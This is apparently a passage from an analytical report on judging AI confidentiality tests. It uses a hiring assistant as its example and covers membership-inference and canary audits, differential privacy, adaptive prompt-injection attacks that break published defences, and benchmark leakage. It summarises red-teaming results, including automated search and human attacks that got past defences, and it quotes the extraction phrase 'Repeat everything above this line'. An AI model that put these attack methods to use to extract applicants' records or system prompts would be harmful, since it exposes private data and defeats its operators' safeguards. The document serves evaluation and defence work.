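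Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models for an audit, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries, artificial records designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. They trained 64 models per defence and included each canary in the training data of half of them. The table gives the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Ordinary images, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack | Classification accuracy |
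|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Differentially private, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| Differentially private, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
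| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The better test raised the measured exposure of the five defences by a factor of 7 to 56 and changed their order. Data-free distillation had looked the safest but turned out to be the second worst, so a buyer relying on the standard score would have chosen badly.

For a fixed suite, the choice of canaries matters even more than the size of the underestimate. Mislabelled images worked well against HAMP, RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, but against SELENA the true-positive rate was only 13.8%. Aerni and colleagues reasoned that near-duplicates could carry a wrong label into SELENA's final model, and adding a duplicate of each mislabelled image raised the rate to 52.7%. Self-supervised training largely ignores labels, so for that defence they used out-of-place images from another dataset. A vendor who used only mislabelled images for every product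 would have seriously underestimated the risk in two of the five defences.

The differentially private models did best among models of similar accuracy, although Aerni and colleagues had tuned them so heavily for accuracy that their formal guarantees were meaningless. But when the researchers pushed accuracy to 91.8%, the true-positive rate on canaries rose to 63.2%.

The experiments used a single collection of small images, and the models were far simpler than a language model, so the percentages don't apply to the hiring assistant. The averaging problem is still relevant, because it follows from how averages are calculated.

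### One exposed person in a good average

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It ignores every record except one, which we can call Ana's. It outputs 1 if that record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. Anyone who sees the output knows for certain whether Ana's record is there, and learns nothing about anyone else.

Now suppose an evaluator tests this system on a set D that contains |D| records, each with an even chance of having been in the training data. For everyone except Ana, the attacker can only guess, so a record that was in the training data is no more likely to attract the guess "member" than one that wasn't. These records add equally to the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. For Ana alone, the attacker can always be right. Her record is one of |D|, so it can raise the true-positive rate above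 the false-positive rate by at most 1/|D|:

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

With 10,000 applications and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The system would pass at almost any mark based on this average, even though it exposes Ana completely. The provider can improve the score by adding 40,000 more applications to the test, which lowers the limit to 0.102% but leaves Ana just as exposed.

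A pass mark of 495 blocked attacks out of 500 has the same weakness, because the five successful attacks could all expose the same applicant. To protect individuals, a pass mark must apply to the most exposed person, so the tester must find that person or plant a canary that is at least as exposed.

### Privacy audits of language models

The likelihood-ratio attack needs many shadow models, and training even one copy of a large language model is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test the attack. They report its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7.

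Later work disagrees on how much weight the attack deserves. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still calls it the gold standard for high-precision inference, but notes that it relies on hundreds of shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that researchers have overstated its effectiveness against well-trained models, and describes it as better for ranking records by exposure than for identifying members in a single run. That finding is good news for providers, but the attack's score is a poor basis for a pass mark, because a low score may mean either that the model is private or that testers lacked the compute to run the attack properly.

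A low membership score also doesn't rule out extraction. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, that each contained a real email address or phone number. He gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, the words just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model printed the exact address or number and did not do so after unrelated text. The rate was 35.8% for code and similar text and 12.1% for prose. Yet when Maricato used the same kind of sampling to distinguish documents the model was trained on from those it wasn't, it added nothing significant to what a simple classifier could tell from the documents alone.

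Hayes and colleagues used a membership inference attack to pick the 1,000 records most likely to be in one model's training set, and 713 of them were. But an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. Membership inference and extraction therefore need separate tests and pass marks.

Noor and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the hiring company's situation. They fine-tuned four small language models on data containing 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before each secret and checked whether the model completed it with the secret. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the extraction rate was 16.4% for secrets that appeared 5 times, 64.4% for those that appeared 10 times and 94.7% for those that appeared 20 times. For Gemma-3-1B, the rate at 20 appearances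 was only 7.7%. The result for one base model may therefore not predict the result for another, even with identical fine-tuning data. Someone who has applied for twenty vacancies may also be far more exposed than the typical applicant, so an average could understate their risk.

The membership scores were poor predictors of which secrets the models would reveal. One recent method had an AUC of 0.544 for this task, barely better than guessing, although it was very good at recognising training records in some of the models. Noor and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and warn that larger models may behave differently.

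Canary audits of language models work much as they do for images. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 artificial texts of each type they compared, planted half of them in a collection of company emails, and fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on that collection. They then compared the model's behaviour on the two halves. If the model completes the planted texts more accurately than the others, or assigns them higher probability, it has memorised something about them.

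The result again depends on the canaries. The most effective were texts that a language model had written at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more random. In some tests of differentially private models, only these canaries showed significant disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a good audit result is necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which also uses planted secrets, warns against treating its measurements as privacy guarantees for natural training records.

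Canaries are also hard for vendors of ready-made suites to use, because someone has to plant them before training, and a vendor who receives the finished assistant can no longer do so. The hiring company could plant a vendor's canaries during fine-tuning, but the audit would then be part of the development process and would cover only the fine-tuning records.

An audit also cannot rely on loss alone. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built a model release in which one special prompt recovers a text word for word, while standard loss-based audits find nothing. Creating such a release requires control over the model's training and release, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. It matters most when the company that trained the model has a reason to hide what the model contains.

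### What 1,000 clean attempts show

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to obtain an applicant's record, and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the tester sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

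The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3% per attempt. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n clean attempts is 3/n.

Attackers can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 95%. The true rate may be much lower than the 0.3% bound, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish a secure assistant from one that an attacker would very probably breach with as many attempts as the tester made.

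The pass mark of 495 out of 500 is even weaker. If exactly five attacks succeed, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.1%. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 33 attempts.

A provider can work out how much testing it needs from the attack it fears. For example, a competitor with a licence might send 100,000 queries. To keep the chance of even one success below 5%, the success rate per query has to be below about one in two million. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about 5.8 million attempts without a success. That many attempts may be feasible in an automated test of short prompts, but not in a test where people read every answer. The easiest record in the study by Hayes and colleagues had a success rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt, so a test of 1,000 attempts on it would find no successes 99% of the time.

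All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that future inputs resemble the tested ones. A thousand rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to a thousand independent ones. Attackers choose inputs because they work, so attacks on a deployed system need not resemble the test, as experiments with adaptive attackers on language-model defences confirm. More attempts of the same kind narrow the statistical bound but do not make the test more representative of such attacks.

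The assumption is much more reasonable for accidental disclosure. A pass mark based on sampling makes good sense in this case, because if the hiring company checks the answers to a random sample of recruiters' everyday questions, the bound is evidence about how the assistant will handle next month's everyday questions, as long as the assistant and its users stay much the same.

### Differential privacy

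For one kind of secret, a provider can prove a limit instead of estimating it from samples. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) give the standard definition of differential privacy in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one example, and any set R of possible results,

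P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ

Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the trained model would look almost the same whether or not a given application was in the data. With ε = 5 the factor is about 148.

The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary training, which repeatedly calculates how each example would shift the model's parameters and applies the average shift. DP-SGD caps the size of each example's shift, then adds random noise to the total, so that no single example has much influence.

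The guarantee holds for every attack on the finished model and for any number of queries. Differential privacy therefore gives the strongest support for the premise that a confidentiality requirement can be a measurable pass mark. A standard could require ε and δ below stated values, and the provider could prove compliance without assuming anything about future attackers.

The values are hard to choose. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, researchers have no consensus on what ε should be. The same ε can also correspond to very different guarantees. For one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, an earlier analysis limited an attacker's accuracy at guessing membership to about 98%, while Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a limit of about 68%.

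Protecting privacy also reduces accuracy. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, DP-SGD with ε = 5 reduced the number of successful secret extractions to 0 in 9,600 attempts. But LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy on a language-reasoning task was only 47%, compared with 81% when they capped each example's influence without adding noise. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell less, from 86% to 74%.

Noor and colleagues caution that zero observed extractions do not show that extraction is impossible. The formal guarantee doesn't rule it out either for secrets that appear 50 times, because it covers one training example at a time. Under the standard rule, 50 copies multiply ε by 50, which gives a factor of e^250, too large to be a useful limit. Their result for the most repeated secrets therefore rests on the extraction tests alone.

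Another weakness, shown by Che and colleagues, is that differential privacy guarantees protection against extraction only if the secret is already hard enough to guess. When δ is zero, an attacker's chance of success can be up to e^ε times what it would be without the model. With ε = 5, the chance of guessing a random seven-digit number rises from one in ten million to at most about one in 67,000, and the chance of guessing a four-digit code rises from one in 10,000 to at most about one in 67. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an applicant mentioned a disability, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

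Most of the assistant's secrets are outside the guarantee altogether:

- The current applicants' CVs and the system prompt are not training data, so noise added during training doesn't protect them.
- The model's parameters can be differentially private and still easy to copy. The guarantee limits what they reveal about the training records, not who can obtain them.
- Patterns across many records survive. If the employer's past decisions disadvantaged older applicants, the model can learn and reveal that, because it doesn't depend on any one application.

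The guarantee therefore covers only the fine-tuning records, and only in part. An assessor can't verify it by sending prompts. Someone has to inspect the training code, the noise settings and how the company divided its data into examples. Testing can still help, because a canary audit can turn differences in loss into a lower bound on ε, as *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) describes. If the company claims ε = 2 and the audit shows that ε is at least 6, the implementation has an error. A lower bound below 2 is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

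### Who should set the pass mark

Along with a percentage, a usable pass mark must specify the secret, the attacker's access and number of attempts, what counts as success, and whether the limit applies to the average record or the most exposed one. "Resists 99% of attacks" specifies none of these, while "An attacker with a recruiter's account and 10,000 queries has less than a 1% chance of obtaining any given applicant's medical note" specifies most of them. A tester can produce evidence about the second claim, but only for the kinds of attack tried.

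Vendors see many systems and know which scoring rules fail, so they are well placed to choose the measure. They are a poor choice to set the limit, because a vendor will lose customers if most of them fail, and it knows nothing about what a particular employer stores. The provider knows the system and must justify its thresholds under the Act, but it saves money when the limit is lenient. The people whose records could be exposed have the strongest interest in a strict limit, but neither a vendor's suite nor internal control gives them a role in setting it.

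It would be better for measurement specialists to define and update the metrics, and for a public authority or standards body to set the minimum scores. That body would consult groups representing applicants and workers, and set a separate minimum for each kind of secret, stricter for medical notes than for a system prompt. The provider would have to explain why its system needs no more than the minimum. Some minimums will look arbitrary, but one set openly by a public body is easier to challenge and correct than one inside a vendor's scoring script.

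## Fixed tests against attackers who adapt

Even a pass mark carefully set by a public body applies only to the attacks in the suite. A pass is evidence of security only if resisting those attacks predicts resistance to unlisted ones. Researchers have tested this premise by taking defences that scored well on fixed tests and letting attackers study them before attacking.

### The average attack and the best attack

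Let p(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a given system. The score on a suite of n attacks is their average success rate:

suite score = (1/n) · Σ p(aᵢ)

An attacker with a budget B of money, time, skill and queries can find some set of attacks A(B) and will use the best of them. Security against that attacker depends on

max p(a), over all a in A(B)

Since the attacker could buy the suite, assume that A(B) includes the listed attacks. The gap between the two quantities then has two parts:

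(best listed − average listed) + (best available − best listed)

A provider can eliminate the first part of the gap by reporting the worst result on the list instead of the average. The second part depends on attacks that nobody ran, so no one can calculate it from the suite's results.

Suppose one of the 500 test attacks on the hiring assistant works half the time and the other 499 never work. The suite score is 0.1%, and the best listed attack succeeds 50% of the time. Neither figure reflects the risk from an attacker who knows an unlisted wording that obtains an applicant's file 98% of the time. If one in a hundred new wordings an attacker tries works this well, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99^300). An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer.

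The premise could still be true in practice if systems with low suite scores also tend to resist the best available attack, which experiments can test.

### Twelve defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models against adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own evaluations. The adaptive attacks used gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. For the human red-teaming, the researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

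Attack success rose above 90% against most of the 12 defences. Two of them work only by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks part of the text to indicate what the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the automated search succeeded above 95% of the time.

The researchers tested eight of the defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) does office tasks while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The table gives the success rates of the benchmark's fixed attack and then of the automated search for three underlying models. The third model, MetaSecAlign, is also one of the 12 defences and was trained to ignore injected instructions.

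| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
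| Model Armor (detector) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The GPT-5 Mini column counts most against the premise. The fixed attack failed every time, with or without a defence, so all eight versions had a perfect score. The search then succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. A buyer who saw only the fixed-test scores could not have told the best version from the worst, or known that either was vulnerable.

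The table also qualifies the headline figures. Against the two prompt defences, the search came close to or exceeded 95% on most models, but it reached only 47% and 69% on GPT-5 Mini. How much a fixed score misleads therefore depends on the underlying model.

When the automated search succeeded, it was often quick, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. In 29 scenarios that both the search and human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this compares a group of people with a single automated run. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

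*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, who bypassed eight defences against injected instructions with a success rate above 50% for each.

The table is limited because its fixed attack is a single template. A vendor's suite with hundreds of varied attacks would presumably catch more, so the gap may be smaller for a good suite.

### Which results concern disclosure

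Some of these tests have little to do with confidentiality. Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content such as instructions for weapons. Attack success rates against them reached 98% and 100%, but a model can produce harmful content without revealing anyone's records. In the test of StruQ, the attacker tried to make the model print a chosen phrase, and in the test of Data Sentinel, to make it do a different task. Neither test measured disclosure, although control over a model's output can lead to it.

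The AgentDojo tests are closer to the hiring assistant's situation, because the attacker's goals include sending private information to an outsider. But other goals include deleting files and sending harmless emails, and the published success rates combine all of them, so they don't measure disclosure alone. Aerni and colleagues broke defences against membership inference, which is more direct evidence that adaptive attacks matter for disclosure.

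*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured disclosure of a system prompt containing three secrets. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round against an undefended system and systems with various defences, and learned from the replies. After 25 rounds, it had fully broken only the undefended system. In later rounds it obtained secrets despite input screening (round 39), written security rules (49), markers around the user's text (84), a ranking of instructions by priority (247) and the sandwich defence (277). A test that stopped after 50 rounds, or 500 attempts, would have missed the last three failures.

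The researchers' output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, let nothing through in three runs of 5,000 attempts each. That result is weaker than it looks, because the scoring program also searched for exact text, so both would have missed a paraphrased or encoded secret. More surprisingly, with all the other defences combined and no output filter, the model disclosed fragments in 23 of 5,000 attempts but never a secret. The main experiments ran with the model's built-in safety filters off. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

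### Why training on known attacks did not generalise

Three of the 12 defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Their designers hoped that varied examples would teach the model to resist attacks in general. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed AgentDojo attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their search.

They give two reasons. Collections of known attacks are small, so a model can learn what those attacks look like without learning to distinguish an attack from a legitimate instruction. People can also phrase an attack in endlessly many ways, so new attacks will fall outside the collection. In most machine learning, an overfitted model still does fairly well on new examples because they resemble the old ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that don't.

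Training can protect better if it generates new attacks against the current version of the model at every step, as researchers found with image classifiers. Even then, it protects only against the kind of attack used in training.

Many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. The detectors already interfered with legitimate tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without Protect AI's detector and 39% with it.

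### The precedent of image recognition

The same thing happened earlier with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how designers proposed defences that did well in tests, and others broke them with stronger attacks. For example, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference.

Researchers responded with standard attacks. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attack programs into AutoAttack and re-tested more than 50 defended models. All but one proved less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack then became the basis of a public leaderboard.

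AutoAttack is an encouraging precedent for a standard test because it was far better than what came before. It composes a new attack for each image, so it is adaptive in a way that a list of prompts isn't. But it doesn't change its method to suit the defence, and a later attack by Guo and colleagues outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. Averages were misleading here too. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in leading models.

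Automated attacks that need little compute break image defences more reliably than any human does, but human experts still often outperform automated attacks on language models. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of security for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

### Results from 2026

Newer models resist the old fixed attacks almost completely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) dates this to mid-2025. The Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents and tested it on 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, by the model powering the agents and the number of attempts allowed.

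| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

The first row shows A(B) growing. The weaker attacker never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but a stronger one with about twice as many attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Recent Gemini models had also let through less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public competition, and a vendor could hardly assemble a better fixed collection. The scenarios differ, so the one-third and 1% figures aren't strictly comparable. The attacker's goals were harmless actions rather than data theft, and the researchers had switched off the Gemini defences that work outside the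 model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust. Only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, yet participants succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor who collects attacks from weak or old models can therefore produce a suite in which every attack fails against a strong model, even though people can break that model with attacks designed for it.

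Some defences have done better under adaptive attack. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) presents one that revises itself after failures. Its best versions held two adaptive attacks to success rates of 26.5% and 4.8%. *APEX* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate on two benchmarks, while the agent remained useful. Designers have also started to use more demanding tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), for example, uses six adaptive attacks.

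These results are evidence against the idea that every defence fails once the attacker adapts. They don't restore the premise, because they come from adaptive tests, and how convincing a zero is depends on how strong the attacker was. In a separate experiment on AgentDojo, *APEX* found that one ready-made adaptive attack did little better than the original fixed attacks.

### Attackers with small budgets

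Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Many real attackers have much less computing power. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV gets one attempt per application and probably never sees how the assistant reacted. In the 2026 competition, by contrast, participants saw the agent's whole conversation and could try again immediately. Dziemian and colleagues accept that their conditions were more permissive than real life.

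Attacks developed on one model also transferred poorly to others in one study. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, developed attacks on a small open model and tried them on four commercial ones. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on three of them and at most 7.7% of the time on the fourth. Google DeepMind (2025) concedes that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

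A security claim needs to specify the attacker's budget, because a defence that an expert could break in a month may be good enough for a system with little to disclose. A fixed suite's score doesn't include a budget, so it would be 0.1% whether the next successful attack cost ten euros or a million. An adaptive test can record the effort that went into it, and security certification schemes already score attacks by the effort they require.

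Some attackers can make many attempts. The curious recruiter can question the assistant all day, and a competitor with a licence can send far more than the 110 queries that a typical successful search needed. Repetition alone helps the attacker. When the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) repeated its attacks on agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Hofer and colleagues found that their best attack on GPT-5 succeeded in about 5% of trials but worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Attackers also need less skill than before, since they can now rent a model that does the searching.

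The premise is reasonable for one kind of attacker, someone who copies known attacks from the internet and gives up when they fail. If the suite contains those attacks and is up to date, a pass is good evidence that this attacker will fail.

### Whole products

Most of the 12 defences came from research papers, and the researchers tested each one alone. A commercial product may combine several defences with query limits, alarms and staff who suspend suspicious accounts. An attacker who needs 100 attempts may therefore lose the account after 20. Google describes layered defences of this kind for its Workspace office software, and it updates them as its own red teams and outside programmes discover new attacks.

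This is a fair but partial limit on the study, because Model Armor is a commercial Google product and companies also released the Protect AI and PromptGuard detectors. Combining detectors did not stop the attacks either. In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash when it was protected by all the defences that Google supplies to customers. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with 25 queries each, a much lower success rate than against the bare model.

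The argument also does little for a fixed suite, which measures prevention and hardly exercises the alarms, the staff or the engineers.

### Skill and reproducibility

Adaptive tests are hard to repeat, and the critics have the stronger argument on this point. Hofer and colleagues ran the same attack method on GPT-5 with two different models doing the attacking. One version of the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time with the weaker attacker and 4.7% with the stronger. Kurakin and colleagues complain that outsiders can't reproduce most adaptive attackers because the developers withhold code and models for fear of misuse. The only open one they could find succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. A provider could choose a laboratory with a weak attacker and truthfully report that it had passed an adaptive test.

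A tester can reduce the problem by fixing the attacking model and the time allowed in advance, along with the other terms a usable pass mark needs. Two laboratories that follow the same conditions may still disagree, but a reader can see how hard each one tried. Breaches are easier to check than clean results. If one laboratory obtains an applicant's medical note, it can hand over the successful input for another laboratory to run several times. A clean result can't be checked this way, so its value depends on who was attacking.

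The fixed suite is more reproducible, but a reproducible result, such as GPT-5 Mini's 0%, is little help in predicting what an attacker will achieve.

### Systems that cannot reach the data

A more promising reply is to limit which files the model receives, so that confidentiality doesn't depend on recognising attacks. If ordinary program code lets the assistant retrieve only the files for a recruiter's own vacancies, no wording can make the model print a file that it never received. Programmers made SQL injection, an old attack on databases, manageable in a similar way, by separating commands from data instead of trying to spot malicious input.

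CaMeL applies this idea to AI agents. One model plans the actions from the user's request alone, and a second reads untrusted text but cannot change the plan. Code then checks each action against a policy. Nasr and colleagues excluded such designs from their study because attacks would be bound to fail in most of its scenarios, but they note that the designs suit only some tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but the agent became far less useful.

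Evidence from adaptive attacks is thin so far. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed against Progent did no better, at 2.6%. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they call the result consistent with the hypothesis that such defences are harder to attack, not proof of it.

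These designs are also weakest at protecting confidentiality. Narisetty and colleagues find that most control an agent's actions well but are poor at preventing data leaks, especially through side channels, where an attacker infers a secret from indirect signs. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticises earlier defences on similar grounds. In *A2M* (2026), rules on where information may flow reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack to between 11% and 23%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that when one agent passes injected text to another, the second can mistake it for a legitimate instruction and send private information to the attacker.

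Even so, access limits are probably the best protection for the applicants' files. An assessor relying on them has to read the access rules, check that the code enforces them on every route to the files, and look for side channels. A test suite can help confirm that the limits are switched on, but the case for security then depends on the design and no longer on the second premise.

The fine-tuning records are harder to protect because whatever the model has memorised from them is in its parameters, which it uses for every answer. The company therefore can't withhold that information from one recruiter and allow it to another. It would have to remove the sensitive records before training or limit what the model can learn from each one.

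## Test questions that leak into training

Even against people who copy known attacks, a pass is good evidence only if the provider did not use the test questions to build the system. This condition fails when there is test leakage, meaning that test questions, or close variants of them, enter the data or feedback that developers use to build the system.

A score can lose its meaning in four ways:

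- Published questions end up in training data by accident.
- A developer deliberately trains on the suite or on paraphrases of it.
- A provider submits version after version until one passes.
- A system behaves differently during a test than in ordinary use.

Most of the evidence comes from capability tests, which check whether a model can solve problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. They are an imperfect guide to confidentiality tests, where a refusal is the right answer to nearly every question. A model can probably learn to pass a confidentiality test from far fewer examples than it would need for a mathematics test, where each question has its own answer.

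### Published questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, where anyone can copy a public test. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups also carry questions into training data, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even tests with restricted access can enter indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's output. The leak can happen without the hiring company's involvement, in the general-purpose model it built on, whose training data it has never seen.

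One way to measure the effect of leaked questions is to write a new test that closely matches a public one and compare models' scores on the two. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems from 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. They checked that the two sets matched. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so harder questions could not explain a drop in a model's score.

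Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect other causes as well, such as developers collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

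The good result for leading models is less reassuring for confidentiality. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems, whether or not they had seen the old ones. Refusals have generalised less well. In the adaptive experiments, defences trained on known attacks failed against new ones.

Researchers can demonstrate leakage directly in some recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four public base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced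 9%.

When the researchers counted every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. The penalty probably overstates the effect of memorisation, because a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised. But a buyer could not tell from the original score how much of it came from memorisation.

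Test questions leak into the training data of closed models too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model prompted three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about a public set of 500 programming tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set.

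If a model recites a test question, that proves the question leaked into its training data, but a question may have leaked even if the model doesn't recite it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that when a model's parameters are not public, "unknown" is often the truthful answer to whether its training data included the test questions.

An attack prompt that enters the training data alone probably has little effect on a confidentiality score. The effect is larger when the prompt appears with a refusal or a label such as "harmful". The assistant may then refuse "Repeat everything above this line" but still give its confidential ranking criteria to someone who asks for them as a checklist.

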